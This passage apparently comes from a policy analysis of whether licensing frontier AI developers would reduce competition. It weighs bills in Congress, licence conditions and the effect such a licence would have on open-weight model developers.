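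They also disagree about which developers could reach the frontier if no licence were required. If Sutton is right and followers cannot afford to catch up, a licence would keep out few potential entrants. Open-weight models trail the leaders by only four months, which suggests that there are several potential entrants. But staying that close on a small budget doesn't prove that a company could overtake the leaders.

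The bills now in Congress seem unlikely to have a large effect on the number of frontier developers, because the costs are probably small for the companies with the heaviest duties. A licence with strict security and monitoring conditions would be more likely to concentrate the industry, especially if it applied to every model above a fixed threshold. Such a law would probably affect open-weight developers first, and it is unclear whether they could meet safety conditions without controlling every copy of their models.
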